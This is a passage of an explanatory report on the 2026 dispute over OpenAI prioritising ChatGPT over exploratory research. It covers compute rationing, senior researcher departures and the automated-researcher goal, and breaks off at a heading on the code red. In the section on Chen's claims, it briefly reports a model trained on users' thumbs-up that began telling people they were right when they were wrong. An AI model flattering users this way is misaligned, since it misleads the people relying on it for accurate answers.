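# OpenAI's ChatGPT priority and the departure of senior research staff, February 2026

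## What the Financial Times reported, and the company it described

OpenAI is a San Francisco company that develops artificial intelligence and sells access to it, mainly through the chatbot ChatGPT. On 3 February 2026 the Financial Times published an article by Cristina Criddle about a change in how the company used its staff, money and computers. She wrote that OpenAI was prioritising improvements to ChatGPT over long-term research, and that senior people had left as a result. Her sources were 10 current and former employees. The Irish Times also ran the article, under the title *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

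Criddle named three of the people who had left: Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research; Andrea Vallone, who led research on how ChatGPT should respond in sensitive cases; and Tom Cunningham, an economist. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, rejected her account and told her that long-term research still used most of the company's computing capacity.

### The claims and their sources

The article's claims rest on different sources, and a reader could accept some and doubt others. In the table, "compute" means processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres. A "large language model", the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

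| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| OpenAI moved resources from experimental work to its large language models | 10 current and former employees, unnamed |
| Executives often refused compute to researchers outside language models, or granted too little to test an idea | "Multiple people close to the company", unnamed |
| The teams behind Sora (video) and DALL-E (images) felt neglected and short of resources | People familiar with the matter, unnamed |
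| OpenAI wound down other projects unrelated to language models over the past year | One person, unnamed |
| OpenAI reorganised its teams around ChatGPT | Other unnamed people |
| Tworek, Vallone and Cunningham left over the shift | The newspaper's own statement, with details mostly from unnamed people |
| Long-term research still takes most of OpenAI's compute and investment | Mark Chen, on the record |
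| OpenAI's advantage now lies in its users' habits more than in its research | Jenny Xiao, on the record |

Only two people spoke to the Financial Times under their own names, and neither made the complaint. Xiao is a partner at the investment firm Leonis Capital and a former OpenAI researcher. "The moat has shifted from research to user behaviour," she said, meaning that rivals would find it harder to take OpenAI's users than to match its models. She was giving an investor's view of strategy and offered no evidence about how OpenAI divides its chips.

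People who work at a company, or still hold its shares, have ordinary reasons to withhold their names. Ten is a good number of sources for a newspaper story, but it is small compared with the size of the company. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi for the news site The Information, put the staff at roughly 4,000 in January 2026, and Chen has put the research organisation at about 500. Ten well-placed people can know a great deal about 500 colleagues, but Criddle's readers cannot tell how well placed these ten were, how many came from the teams that lost out, or how many had already left.

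The larger difficulty is that the anonymous claims include no quantities. Nobody told the newspaper how many requests for compute OpenAI refused, how large they were, or what proportion it had refused a year or two earlier. Without that last figure it is hard to tell whether the policy changed, and OpenAI researchers had complained of refusals before. Fortune (2024) described a system of quarterly compute budgets, with "flex" requests for projects that came up between budget meetings. Its sources said managers routinely turned down flex requests from the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised that team a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and the team never received anything near it. Refusals in 2025 therefore don't by themselves show a change of direction. The new elements in Criddle's account, if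 accurate, are that the refusals fell on people working outside language models and became more frequent.

Chen's answer has the same weakness. He gave no figure for "the majority of our compute and investment", and he did not define the long-term, foundational research that he said received it.

### When the three left

The three exits took place over about four months, and most of that time fell in 2025.

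- **September 2025.** Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). Cunningham lists the move on his own CV as one from OpenAI to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in 2025.
- **October 2025.** OpenAI staff learned from an internal announcement that Vallone would leave.
- **November 2025.** The magazine Wired made her departure public. She would go at the end of the year, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* relayed.
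- **December 2025.** Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT, an internal order to put its improvement first. In the same month Cunningham's exit became widely known through Wired's reporting.
- **5 January 2026.** Tworek announced that he was leaving, a date that comes from Core Memory's *He Left OpenAI To Think Bigger* (2026), a podcast interview with him.
- **January 2026.** Vallone joined Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival among the newer AI companies.
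- **3 February 2026.** The Financial Times published Criddle's article.

Only Tworek left in early 2026, so accounts that date all three exits to that period are wrong. The mistake is easy to make because most readers saw the three names together in February. Sen (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Focus Triggers Senior Staff Exodus*, summarised the story for the financial news service Benzinga and gave no dates for the exits. The American Bazaar wrote of a wave of exits "following orders" from Altman to move resources into ChatGPT. If those orders are the code red, that sequence is wrong for two of the three people, because by then Cunningham had been gone for more than two months and Vallone's colleagues already knew that she was leaving.

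Criddle herself made a looser claim. She wrote that the three had left "in recent months", placed Cunningham's exit in the previous year, and described a shift already under way for some time before December. The dates rule out the explanation that the researchers left in response to Altman's order, but a gradual shift could have influenced all three.

The three also did different jobs. Tworek joined OpenAI in 2019 and worked on GPT-4, ChatGPT and the company's first coding models before he ran the reasoning models team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. In his farewell message he wrote that he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". Of the three, he gave the reason that most plainly matches the newspaper's thesis. Vallone spent three years at the company and founded its Model Policy team, which decided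 how models should respond in sensitive cases and turned those decisions into training and tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* credits her with work on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the reasoning models, so she too had worked on the main products. She did not respond to the Financial Times. Cunningham studied the economic effects of AI and co-wrote a paper on how people use ChatGPT. His complaint was about the independence of that research, not compute.

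### From nonprofit laboratory to $500 billion company

The article drew attention partly because of OpenAI's origin. OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. In the founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described its purpose as advancing AI for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction over the next few years.

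AI research turned out to cost far more than that. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for research and products, and in October 2025 it converted the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, which has ordinary shareholders but must also advance a stated mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them. OpenAI's *Our structure* valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies the $500 billion valuation Criddle used for the whole company. Microsoft then held roughly 27%, and investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%.

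OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, after seven years of developing language models, according to History.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). It began as a research preview, a public trial of unfinished work, and became one of the fastest-growing technology products on record. By the time of the article, 800 million people used it. Sen put OpenAI's 2025 revenue at more than $20 billion and its reported cash losses at more than $17 billion a year. Investors who had bought shares at a $500 billion valuation needed revenue to grow a great deal, and ChatGPT was the obvious source.

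Three executives matter most to the dispute. Altman is chief executive. Jakub Pachocki has been chief scientist since May 2024, when he took over from Sutskever (OpenAI, 2024), and he was the other party in the disagreement that preceded Tworek's exit. Chen, who joined in 2018 when the staff numbered about 20, became chief research officer in March 2025. In OpenAI's *Leadership updates* (2025), Altman said Chen would push the frontier of capability and safety and "tightly integrate research and product development", so that research would turn into products faster. A critic could read this goal of integration as the start of the shift that Criddle described. It fits equally well with what Chen told her, that putting research into use gets researchers feedback faster and makes their science more rigorous.

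### Why researchers compete for compute

A language model begins as a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion of them. In training, a program repeatedly gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Over an enormous number of repetitions, the model acquires grammar, facts and some ability to solve problems. Further training makes it useful as an assistant.

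A reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o1, gets additional training through reinforcement learning. The model works through a problem at length before it answers, and the training reinforces the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Tworek was part of the core group behind o1 and its successor, o3.

Running a trained model to answer users is called inference. One answer takes little compute, but hundreds of millions of people ask for them. Reasoning models use more compute per answer because they produce so much working first.

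All of this runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), and a chip that is answering users cannot run an experiment at the same time. An AI laboratory's inference, the final training run for each released model, and the experiments that precede it therefore compete for the same hardware. More money does not quickly resolve this conflict, since data centres take a long time to build and competitors want the same chips. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, has acknowledged the problem. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* reported on a company video in which he said that demand for products such as image generation was making it hard to launch new features and invest in research. After the release of GPT-5.5 later in 2026, he predicted in taekim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that "There's not going to be enough compute."

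Exploratory research, meaning work on ideas with an uncertain payoff and no planned product, is in a weak position in this competition. A method that works on a small model often fails on a large one, so a researcher must eventually test it at an expensive scale before anyone knows whether it is any good. An experiment given half the compute it needs may produce no usable answer, which is why the Financial Times's sources complained of small compute grants as well as outright refusals.

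At OpenAI, researchers must apply to top executives for the compute credits they need to run a project. Chen described the process in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview published two months before Criddle's article. Every one to two months, he and Pachocki go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them. They deliberately allocate compute according to the ranking, which Chen regards as one way to tell staff what the priorities are. He said the hardest decision is that "this is a project that we just can't fund right now". Other work can exist, but it has to be "clearly number two". He also remarked, apparently in good humour, that people are very creative in the backroom deals they attempt to get GPUs. One of Criddle's anonymous sources may have been describing the same process when they said that for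 anyone outside the central teams the work "becomes increasingly political".

In the interview, Chen confirmed under his own name a few things that the anonymous sources could not settle: OpenAI turns projects down for lack of compute, it ranks some work firmly below the rest, and researchers lobby for chips. The interview does not establish which projects end up at the bottom of the spreadsheet. Chen's position both strengthens and weakens his denial. He and Pachocki probably know how compute is divided better than anyone else at the company, but complaints about that division are also criticisms of their decisions.

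### Three positions

The critics, mostly former and current employees, say OpenAI deprived work outside its main language models of compute and staff, and drove out people who wanted to do it.

Chen, speaking for OpenAI, said that long-term research remains central to the company and takes most of its compute. He said OpenAI has hundreds of projects on questions beyond any single product, and a roadmap towards an "automated researcher" (an AI system that can carry out research projects by itself).

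Some investors and some former employees share the commercial view that OpenAI, in close competition with Google and Anthropic, had to concentrate on what it did best, no matter how much other research it gave up.

These positions overlap more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Nobody in the article disputes that language models come first at OpenAI. The critics and Chen may mean different things by "long-term research", since he did not say whether he includes work on language models. Suppose a team spends two years on better ways to train language models, with no product in view. Chen can count its compute as foundational research, while a critic who wanted to replace the architecture of those models can count the same compute as part of the language model work that OpenAI already puts first. Chen's "majority" and the critics' complaint could then both be accurate. A breakdown of OpenAI's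 compute by purpose would narrow this disagreement, but only if it separated experiments on language models from experiments on alternatives to them.

Defenders of OpenAI's commercial priorities can accept most of the critics' facts. They disagree with the critics about whether OpenAI had a choice, and whether the neglected work would have been worth more than the ground OpenAI would have lost to competitors while pursuing it. Some of this depends on what OpenAI's research produced after February 2026. A narrower question is whether Tworek, Vallone and Cunningham left for the same reason.

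## The critics' case: work outside the main language models was starved

The critics accept that OpenAI's language models keep improving. One person told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that the company treats those models as an engineering problem, scaling up compute, algorithms and data, and is "eking out really big gains from doing that". The critics' complaint is about the company's other research. A team with a proven method can promise executives a gain within months, while one with an untested idea can promise very little and so struggles to get the compute needed to test it. If the critics are right, OpenAI's leaders could sincerely value exploratory research and still run a system in which hardly anyone can do it.

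### From application to refusal

Each application for compute credits competes in a ranking carried out by Chen and Pachocki. Chen told Core Memory that in this ranking it is very important "to keep the core roadmap in focus", and that leaders should tell staff which kinds of results advance the research programme. A proposal to improve the training of language models already fits that roadmap, but someone who proposes a different kind of model has to persuade Chen and Pachocki that the roadmap is incomplete, usually without any large-scale results to show them.

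In the months before February 2026, the newspaper's sources said, such proposals often ended in a refusal or in a grant too small to validate the idea. A researcher who can't get a result convincing enough to justify the next, larger experiment has no new evidence to show executives in the next round.

Tworek described the same problem in a later interview, which 许 summarised in *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年* for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He said that even when a new design works at small scale, its inventor needs approval for a large amount of compute and a team to take it further, and many ideas are abandoned along the way. Scaling up a design could occupy dozens of people for months. At laboratories short of compute, executives want results before they commit chips, but researchers need the chips to get results.

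Tworek's own best-known project did get computing resources. For a long time his attempts to apply reinforcement learning to language models brought no great gains. When an experiment finally showed some promise, Pachocki gave him GPUs and told him to find out whether the method would scale. The team worked much harder once it had the chips, and the result was o1 and o3. The critics have to account for this episode, since a member of OpenAI's leadership, Pachocki, backed an unproven idea on thin evidence. But the idea was a way of improving language models, so the episode doesn't show how a project on something else would have fared with equally thin evidence.

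The frequency of the reviews could also make it harder for long projects to survive, although none of the newspaper's sources raised this. With a review every month or two, a project that needs a year must survive six to twelve of them. As an illustration, if it had a 90% chance of surviving each review, independently of the others, its chance of lasting the year would be about 53% with six reviews (0.9⁶) and about 28% with twelve (0.9¹²). Real reviews aren't independent, and a project that executives have backed once may be safer the next time. Still, teams tuning an existing model can usually report some progress every couple of months, which teams trying to replace it often can't.

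### Why half an experiment may be worth nothing

A partial grant of compute can fail as a compromise, as this invented example shows. With 1 unit of compute, the standard training method gets 50% of answers wrong on a test, and each tenfold increase in compute cuts that error rate by a fifth. A new method starts at 80%, but each tenfold increase cuts its error rate by 35%.

| Compute (units) | Standard method, wrong answers | New method, wrong answers |
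|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 40% | 52% |
| 100 | 32% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 22% |

The new method matches the standard one at about 180 units. The researcher asks for 1,000 units but receives 100, at which the new method still does slightly worse, so an executive with 300 projects to review will probably read the result as a failure. With the full 1,000 units, the new method would have come out ahead. In this case the small grant may have hurt the proposal more than a refusal, because there is now a negative result on file.

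A careful executive would look at the trend as well as the latest result. The new method's disadvantage shrinks from 30 points to 12 and then to 2, and extending the two curves predicts that they will cross. AI laboratories routinely forecast large training runs from small ones this way. But the forecast holds only if the trend continues, and some methods catch up with the standard one and then stop improving. With results only up to 100 units, nobody can distinguish such a method from the one in the table. Researchers know much less about how unfamiliar methods behave as they grow than about familiar ones, so a small grant is least informative for the ideas that depart furthest from current practice.

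The example suggests that an executive can approve many small exploratory projects and learn almost nothing from them, so the number of approved projects would be a poor measure of how much exploratory research a company supports. It doesn't show that OpenAI should have given the full experiment its 1,000 units, because the same amount would cover ten experiments of 100 units each, and some of those might give a clear answer.

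### Politics and status

When small experiments can't settle which idea deserves more compute, researchers have to argue for their ideas, and their standing in the company starts to matter. A former senior employee told the Financial Times that there was some willingness in theory to do other kinds of research, but directing resources to it "was made really difficult". As a result, the employee said, "you always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets". The source who complained of politics outside the central teams also found original blue-sky research "quite tough" at OpenAI.

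These reports describe feelings that are common in large organisations but could still have practical effects. A researcher tired of lobbying can move to a central team or another company, and the neglected project then loses someone who might have produced the result it needed.

The best-documented example of how a researcher's standing affected access to compute predates the dispute over ChatGPT. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the Fortune investigation of the Superalignment team, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said that Bob McGrew, then a vice-president of research, relayed refusals of the team's compute requests, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. He stopped working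 at OpenAI after he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned, and five sources said that the team's compute problems then got worse. One person disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, complained under his own name that they had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Kahn's account makes the later testimony more believable because it describes similar refusals and has a named witness. It also makes the critics' distinction between language models and everything else less clear, since the Superalignment team was short of resources too, even though it wasn't trying to replace language models. The projects that suffered may have been those that didn't help with the next release, whatever kind of model they involved.

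### Tworek's diagnosis of the industry

Tworek made a broader complaint on the record. In a January 2026 Core Memory interview, he said that high-risk, pioneering work had become hard at OpenAI as the company grew more conservative, and that the large AI companies as a whole had become conservative. He had led a project that received a large amount of compute, but had since failed to get what he wanted for research on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning after training.

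His explanation starts with how similar the companies have become. The major laboratories all refine the Transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, and sell products that barely differ, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. Most users can't tell the best models apart, so a company has to keep showing gains to hold its users and justify its spending on GPUs. Business Insider's *OpenAI's recently departed VP of research calls Google's comeback 'OpenAI's fumble'* (2026) quotes Tworek calling the contest an "extremely, extremely brutal and demanding race." He said that trying not to fall behind affects how much risk a company will take. An executive who moves GPUs to an experiment that may fail gives up a fairly reliable improvement to the main model while rivals make that improvement to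 theirs.

In his view, the way companies are organised makes the problem worse, because teams work in silos with defined responsibilities and research across teams is hard. This would be a serious obstacle for anyone who wanted to replace the Transformer, since a new design affects how a company prepares data, trains models and runs them for users. Improving one stage of the existing process requires agreement from far fewer people.

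The last cause he gave is pay, which he called "pretty crazy these days". He argued that researchers who don't want to risk such jobs choose quick successes over long bets. This is the least convincing part of the diagnosis. Someone who has already earned a fortune can recover from a failed project more easily than most people, and Tworek himself resigned. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had reportedly dropped a holding period for new employees' shares, which might in theory leave them freer to pursue unpopular ideas. High pay probably discourages risk most in people who haven't yet received the bulk of it.

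Tworek said that "all major AI companies" must show user growth, pay for GPUs and compete for the best model at the same time. His account is therefore only partly a complaint about ChatGPT. If he is right about the whole industry, a laboratory without a mass-market chatbot would be nearly as cautious, and giving ChatGPT a lower priority would not have made OpenAI much more adventurous. The Financial Times's thesis, however, requires that the push on ChatGPT made OpenAI worse than it would otherwise have been. Tworek came closest to this when he answered a question about advertising in ChatGPT by saying, "It's a business strategy, and I work on training models." The Decoder took the remark as a sign of distance between the company's researchers and its commercial side, but it is not evidence of how OpenAI allocated its chips.

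Other parts of the interview fit the critics' case badly. Tworek called Google's recovery "OpenAI's fumble" and said a company with OpenAI's advantages should have stayed ahead, though he declined to detail its missteps. He also admired Anthropic, which had less compute and a smaller team, for its focus and execution, especially on coding models. Anthropic's success supports concentrating on a few things. OpenAI may have both competed badly with its main models and neglected the alternatives, but more compute for exploratory work would not obviously have kept it ahead of Google, at least in the short run.

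### How far the testimony can be trusted

The Financial Times's sample could overstate the discontent or miss part of it. Researchers who left in frustration had more reason to contact a reporter than those who got the compute they asked for, so a newspaper could probably find ten unhappy people even at a company that treated exploratory research well. But some pressures also discouraged criticism. Kahn reported that in 2024 OpenAI's separation agreements allowed it to reclaim vested shares from former employees who criticised it, and that some of his sources wanted anonymity for this reason. Altman said that OpenAI had never tried to enforce the clause and was changing its paperwork.

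Any system that rations compute turns some researchers down. If executives rejected just one proposal for every ten projects on Chen's list, 30 teams would have a grievance. Some of their ideas would have been bad, and the people who proposed them are poorly placed to judge which. Without a published refusal rate, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was unusually neglectful or turned down a normal share of proposals.

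A later appointment counts against the broadest version of the claim, that OpenAI had no place for alternatives to its existing architecture. 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. But he is one of the most famous researchers in the field and was hired four months after the February article, so his appointment is weak evidence about what a less prominent employee could obtain in 2025. OpenAI may also have wanted him partly because it had neglected architecture research.

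Better evidence would start with the share of requested compute that executives granted each quarter since 2023, with separate figures for language models and all other work. If only the share for other work fell, that would support the critics' claim that something changed. It would not prove that the decisions were wrong, since the proposals might have got worse, so one would also need to know whether executives treated equally promising proposals differently. Figures from Google and Anthropic would help show whether the problem was specific to OpenAI or reflected the industry-wide caution that Tworek described.

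Evidence may also come from people who take refused projects elsewhere. If they get the compute that OpenAI withheld and their methods work at scale, the refusals were serious mistakes. A few failures would be weaker evidence, because most exploratory research fails even when it was right to fund it.

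## OpenAI's case: language models are its long-term research

OpenAI's research leaders say the company already has a long-term project, building an automated researcher, and that the way to do it is to keep improving language models. Someone who holds this view can reject a promising experiment on a different kind of model and sincerely believe that doing so served long-term research.

### What Chen claimed

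The Irish Times gives Chen's reply to the Financial Times in two sentences. They contain three testable claims and some wording that only adds emphasis.

| Part of the reply | What could test it |
|---|---|
| Long-term, foundational research takes most of OpenAI's compute and investment | A breakdown of spending, with a definition of "foundational" |
| Hundreds of "bottom-up" projects explore long-horizon questions beyond any single product | A list of projects, with the compute each received |
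| Putting research into use speeds up feedback and learning, and adds rigour | Cases in which customers' use of a model corrected or improved a research result |
| Such research "remains central", and OpenAI has "never been more confident" in its roadmap | Nothing |

The printed reply does not mention refused requests for compute, or the three people who left.

Its first claim goes further than one Chen made in December 2025, when he told Core Memory that exploration gets more compute than "training the actual artifact", meaning the model that OpenAI releases. That comparison leaves out the compute used to answer users. Suppose a company used 40% of its compute for inference, 35% for exploration and 25% for final training runs. The December claim would be true of that company, but the February claim would be false unless final runs also counted as long-term research. Chen gave no figures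 that would show whether OpenAI divides its compute this way.

The claim about hundreds of projects is consistent with the spreadsheet of about 300 that Chen and Pachocki review only if at least two-thirds of the entries qualify. They might, if "bottom-up" means that a researcher proposed the project and "beyond any single product" includes anything useful to several products. But the count doesn't show how much compute these projects receive.

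Chen has since given an example of how deployment helps research in *OpenAI's Research Playbook* (2026), a Latent Space podcast interview published on 25 June. He said the best-known tests of AI models no longer separate good models from better ones. By watching people use its models for mathematics and software, OpenAI can see how long a task the models can handle before they fail.

Feedback from users can also mislead researchers. According to *Mark Chen on GPT-5's reasoning leap, tool use* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of an interview from 7 August 2025, Chen said that a model trained to earn users' thumbs-up starts telling people they are right when they are wrong. OpenAI had to undo changes that produced this behaviour. Deployment gives researchers more evidence, but it does not by itself make their work more rigorous. The evidence from ChatGPT's users is also about language models,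 so it is of little help to a researcher who wants to build something else.

### From protected exploration to a few large bets

In the same August interview, Chen said that a product research organisation controlled the release schedule and drew on the wider research staff. Exploratory research, he said, was separate and free of pressure to ship, a "lazier pipeline" in which ideas had time to mature.

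In an interview Core Memory published on 1 December, Chen still described OpenAI as a place of exploration. He said it was "a pure AI research company" at its core and did not make a practice of replicating other laboratories' results or catching up with their test scores. An incremental release might put a company ahead for a few weeks or months, he argued, but finding the next paradigm would matter far more. That same month Altman declared the code red, after Google's Gemini 3 had outperformed OpenAI's models on independent tests. The order fits badly with Chen's picture of a company that avoids getting caught up in competition, but it doesn't prove him wrong, because a company can push its product staff hard and leave its exploratory researchers alone.

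Pachocki described the allocation of compute in more detail on the podcast Unsupervised Learning in the spring of 2026. According to The Transcript Desk's edited transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he said that OpenAI explicitly budgets a large chunk of compute for "the most scalable methods", those it considers most responsible for general intelligence in its models. He accepted that this isn't always the most efficient use of the chips, since a little more compute would always speed up some smaller projects. He and his colleagues set priorities by asking whether they understand a method, whether it will scale, and whether later work can build on it.

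In Chiang's unedited transcript in *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Pachocki calls this budget a discipline "we've started keeping". The edited version uses "adopted". Both wordings suggest that the practice had not always existed. Pachocki did not say when it began, but if OpenAI introduced it in 2025, it could explain why researchers outside the main programme found compute harder to get.

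In June 2026 Chen told Latent Space that OpenAI was focusing its bets and trying "a little bit more directive compute allocation". Its leaders give large blocks of compute to three to five bets from each of its research organisations. They also give managers flexible pools of compute to use on ideas they believe in or to adjust the prescribed allocations.

He named the main areas of the research programme:

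- **Pre-training** gives a model broad knowledge of the world.
- **Reinforcement learning** teaches it to reason with that knowledge.
- **Alignment and post-training** shape how the model behaves.

With three to five bets in each of the three areas, OpenAI would have nine to 15 main bets. Researchers in each area also look for new ideas that would make models improve faster with scale. But all three areas are stages in making a language model, and a project to replace language models does not clearly fit in any of them. OpenAI may have had other research groups that Chen did not list.

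Of the points in this account, the flexible pools best answer the critics. Chen said that some core parts of the roadmap began with a researcher who was working without instructions from above and who convinced the leadership with "cold hard evidence". He did not say how large the pools are. If they are small, a manager could support an idea's first experiments but not the large one that might produce such evidence.

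Pachocki also disputed that ChatGPT sets the research agenda. He said that most of OpenAI's research had concerned future capabilities and had "increasingly decoupled" from short-term product strategy. Coding tools, for example, had been a secondary priority for the product side, but he said that this did not reflect research priorities. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that OpenAI's researchers spent their time improving a chatbot, but it does not address the complaint of people who wanted to work on something other than language models.

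### The automated researcher

In September 2025 Chen and Pachocki told the venture capital firm a16z, in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* (2025), that their main target was an automated researcher, a system that automates "the discovery of new ideas". They had in mind discoveries in their own field first, but also in other sciences. They proposed to measure progress by how long a model can keep reasoning productively, which they then put at about one to five hours.

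In a livestream in October 2025, Pachocki said that OpenAI planned a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher by March 2028, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. Other reports of the event give the same dates but differ on how firm the commitment was. In Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman describes the first date less firmly, as "plausible".

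Pachocki distinguishes the intern from the full researcher by how long the system works alone and how precise its instructions must be. An intern can carry out a specific technical idea for improving a model. A full researcher could work from an instruction as vague as "go solve alignment", which Pachocki did not expect any system to be able to do in 2026.

The March 2028 target has since appeared in a softer form. Altman and Pachocki published a new plan in June 2026. According to 新智元's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), a Chinese report on the plan, they expected AI systems to be doing a considerable share of research alongside OpenAI's staff by March 2028, which a system could do without running a whole project by itself. In September, OpenAI returned to the plainer promise of "an automated AI researcher by March of 2028" in *Research acceleration* (2026), and announced that it had reached the intern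 goal.

This target makes the current model's quality matter to long-term research. Pachocki said a research leader would normally try not to worry much about that quality and would look further ahead. But once models do much of the research, their quality helps determine how fast all later research goes, including research on alternatives to language models. In June, Chen said he thought few big new bets remained before models could come up with more of the innovations themselves, and that "the window is small".

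The case for waiting for an automated researcher depends heavily on when it arrives. Suppose a project would take people six years, and an automated researcher arrives after two years and makes the work four times faster. A team that starts at once finishes in three years. A team that waits finishes in three and a half, and the company can use the project's compute for other work during the first two. But if the automated researcher arrives after six years instead of two, the team that waits finishes in seven and a half years, and the team that starts at once finishes in six.

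Pachocki had some direct evidence for his optimism. When mathematicians released a set of unpublished research problems in a challenge called First Proof, a colleague tried them on a model still in training. One problem came from the field of Pachocki's doctorate, and in about an hour the model produced ideas he would have been proud to reach in a week or two.

Success of this kind shows that language models can contribute to research, but not that they can become full researchers without an advance that only exploratory work would produce. Tworek thought continual learning was such an advance, while Pachocki considers it part of what OpenAI is already building. When Latent Space asked Chen whether two or three breakthroughs were still missing, he said there were "many shots on goal" and that he was pretty sure it would work.

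### Why concentrate

OpenAI preferred a few large efforts long before the dispute over ChatGPT. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay on OpenAI's website, Pachocki (2026) dates this preference to around 2017, when several projects kept improving as the company gave them more compute. They included robotics, systems that learned by playing against themselves, and a language model that preceded the GPT series. OpenAI then sought far more compute than it had planned for and turned towards "a small number of very scalable directions". Pachocki regards new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers make along the way, because important ones tend to come from places with a lot of compute.

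Chen points to scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as developers increase compute, data and model size. He says they have held for almost 10 orders of magnitude, a factor of nearly ten billion, and sees no reason for them to stop. He says people have repeatedly announced the end of pre-training, and each time better engineering or a new research insight has removed the obstacle.

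If scale matters this much, dividing the compute among smaller runs produces worse models. In the earlier invented example, one run of the standard training method with 1,000 units of compute produces a model with an error rate of about 26%. Ten runs with 100 units each produce ten models with error rates of 32%, and nobody can combine those results into the better model.

The same arithmetic supports the critics, because the returns diminish. Moving 100 of the 1,000 units to exploratory work would raise the main model's error rate by only about a quarter of a percentage point. An executive who refuses even that needs a further argument. Pachocki's is that each diversion looks small, but there are many worthy candidates. If the company approved five of that size, the main run would lose half its compute and its error rate would rise by nearly two points. A fixed reserve for the main methods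 prevents this gradual loss, but OpenAI's leaders and their critics still disagree about how large the reserve should be.

The historical evidence has a similar limit. It shows very clearly that scaling language models works, but it reveals much less about whether the alternatives would have worked, since few ever received comparable compute. The link Pachocki sees between compute and new algorithms may exist partly because researchers without compute cannot prove that their algorithms matter.

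OpenAI's shift to reasoning models was a large departure from what already worked. Before o1, Chen recalled in June 2026, people inside the company asked, "Why do something when you have a machine that works?" Making reasoning a company-wide bet took conviction from Pachocki, Sutskever and others, and a lot of steering. Chen can fairly cite this as very successful long-term research on language models. A critic can reply that today's main programme would not exist if OpenAI had kept all its compute on the previous one.

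Pachocki has also admitted to misjudging which research would succeed first. He had expected the first big breakthrough to come from something like video generation, and thought that OpenAI would have to make trade-offs to continue its long-term research on text, but text succeeded first. If OpenAI had concentrated entirely on the research he expected to succeed, it would have neglected the text research that made the company successful.

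### Who decides what counts as foundational

Chen and Pachocki rank OpenAI's projects, and Chen told the newspaper that most of the compute goes to foundational research. The same small group therefore decides which projects to fund and which to call foundational. If better language models are the route to an automated researcher, OpenAI can easily defend counting all work on them as long-term research. Under that definition, Chen's claim could remain true even if OpenAI closed every project on other kinds of model.

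The ranking criteria add to the problem because Pachocki's questions, though sensible before an expensive run, favour familiar methods. A project can then rank low and fall outside the roadmap that defines long-term research because it is unfamiliar.

This doesn't mean Chen was being evasive, since somebody has to set priorities. But OpenAI has also judged itself on a related matter. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that the company set the goal of building an automated research intern, defined what would count as one, measured the results and published its own assessment.

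Chen himself has explained why such an arrangement is risky. In the June interview he described the practice of separating the people who write a model's tests from the people who improve the model, so that the test writers have no reason to make the tests easy. OpenAI could apply the same separation to its compute by having someone who does not rank the projects decide which are foundational.

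## The commercial case: competition required concentration

Chen and Pachocki defend the concentration on language models as good research strategy, while some investors and former employees defend it as a commercial necessity. They argue that a company that falls behind its competitors loses the revenue and investment that pay for all its research, including exploratory research. This argument doesn't depend on whether the ideas OpenAI turned down were good.

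Two former employees made versions of this argument in the article The Irish Times carried. One described "a crazy, cut-throat race" to have the best model every quarter, so expensive that companies have to stick to what they know best. The other said it was generally agreed that Google and Anthropic had stronger models, so slowing down was riskier for OpenAI.

OpenAI's finances added to the pressure. Internal forecasts suggested that it would need roughly $200 billion in revenue by 2030 to become profitable, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. At the end of March 2026, OpenAI (2026) put its revenue at $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow about eightfold.

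### The code red

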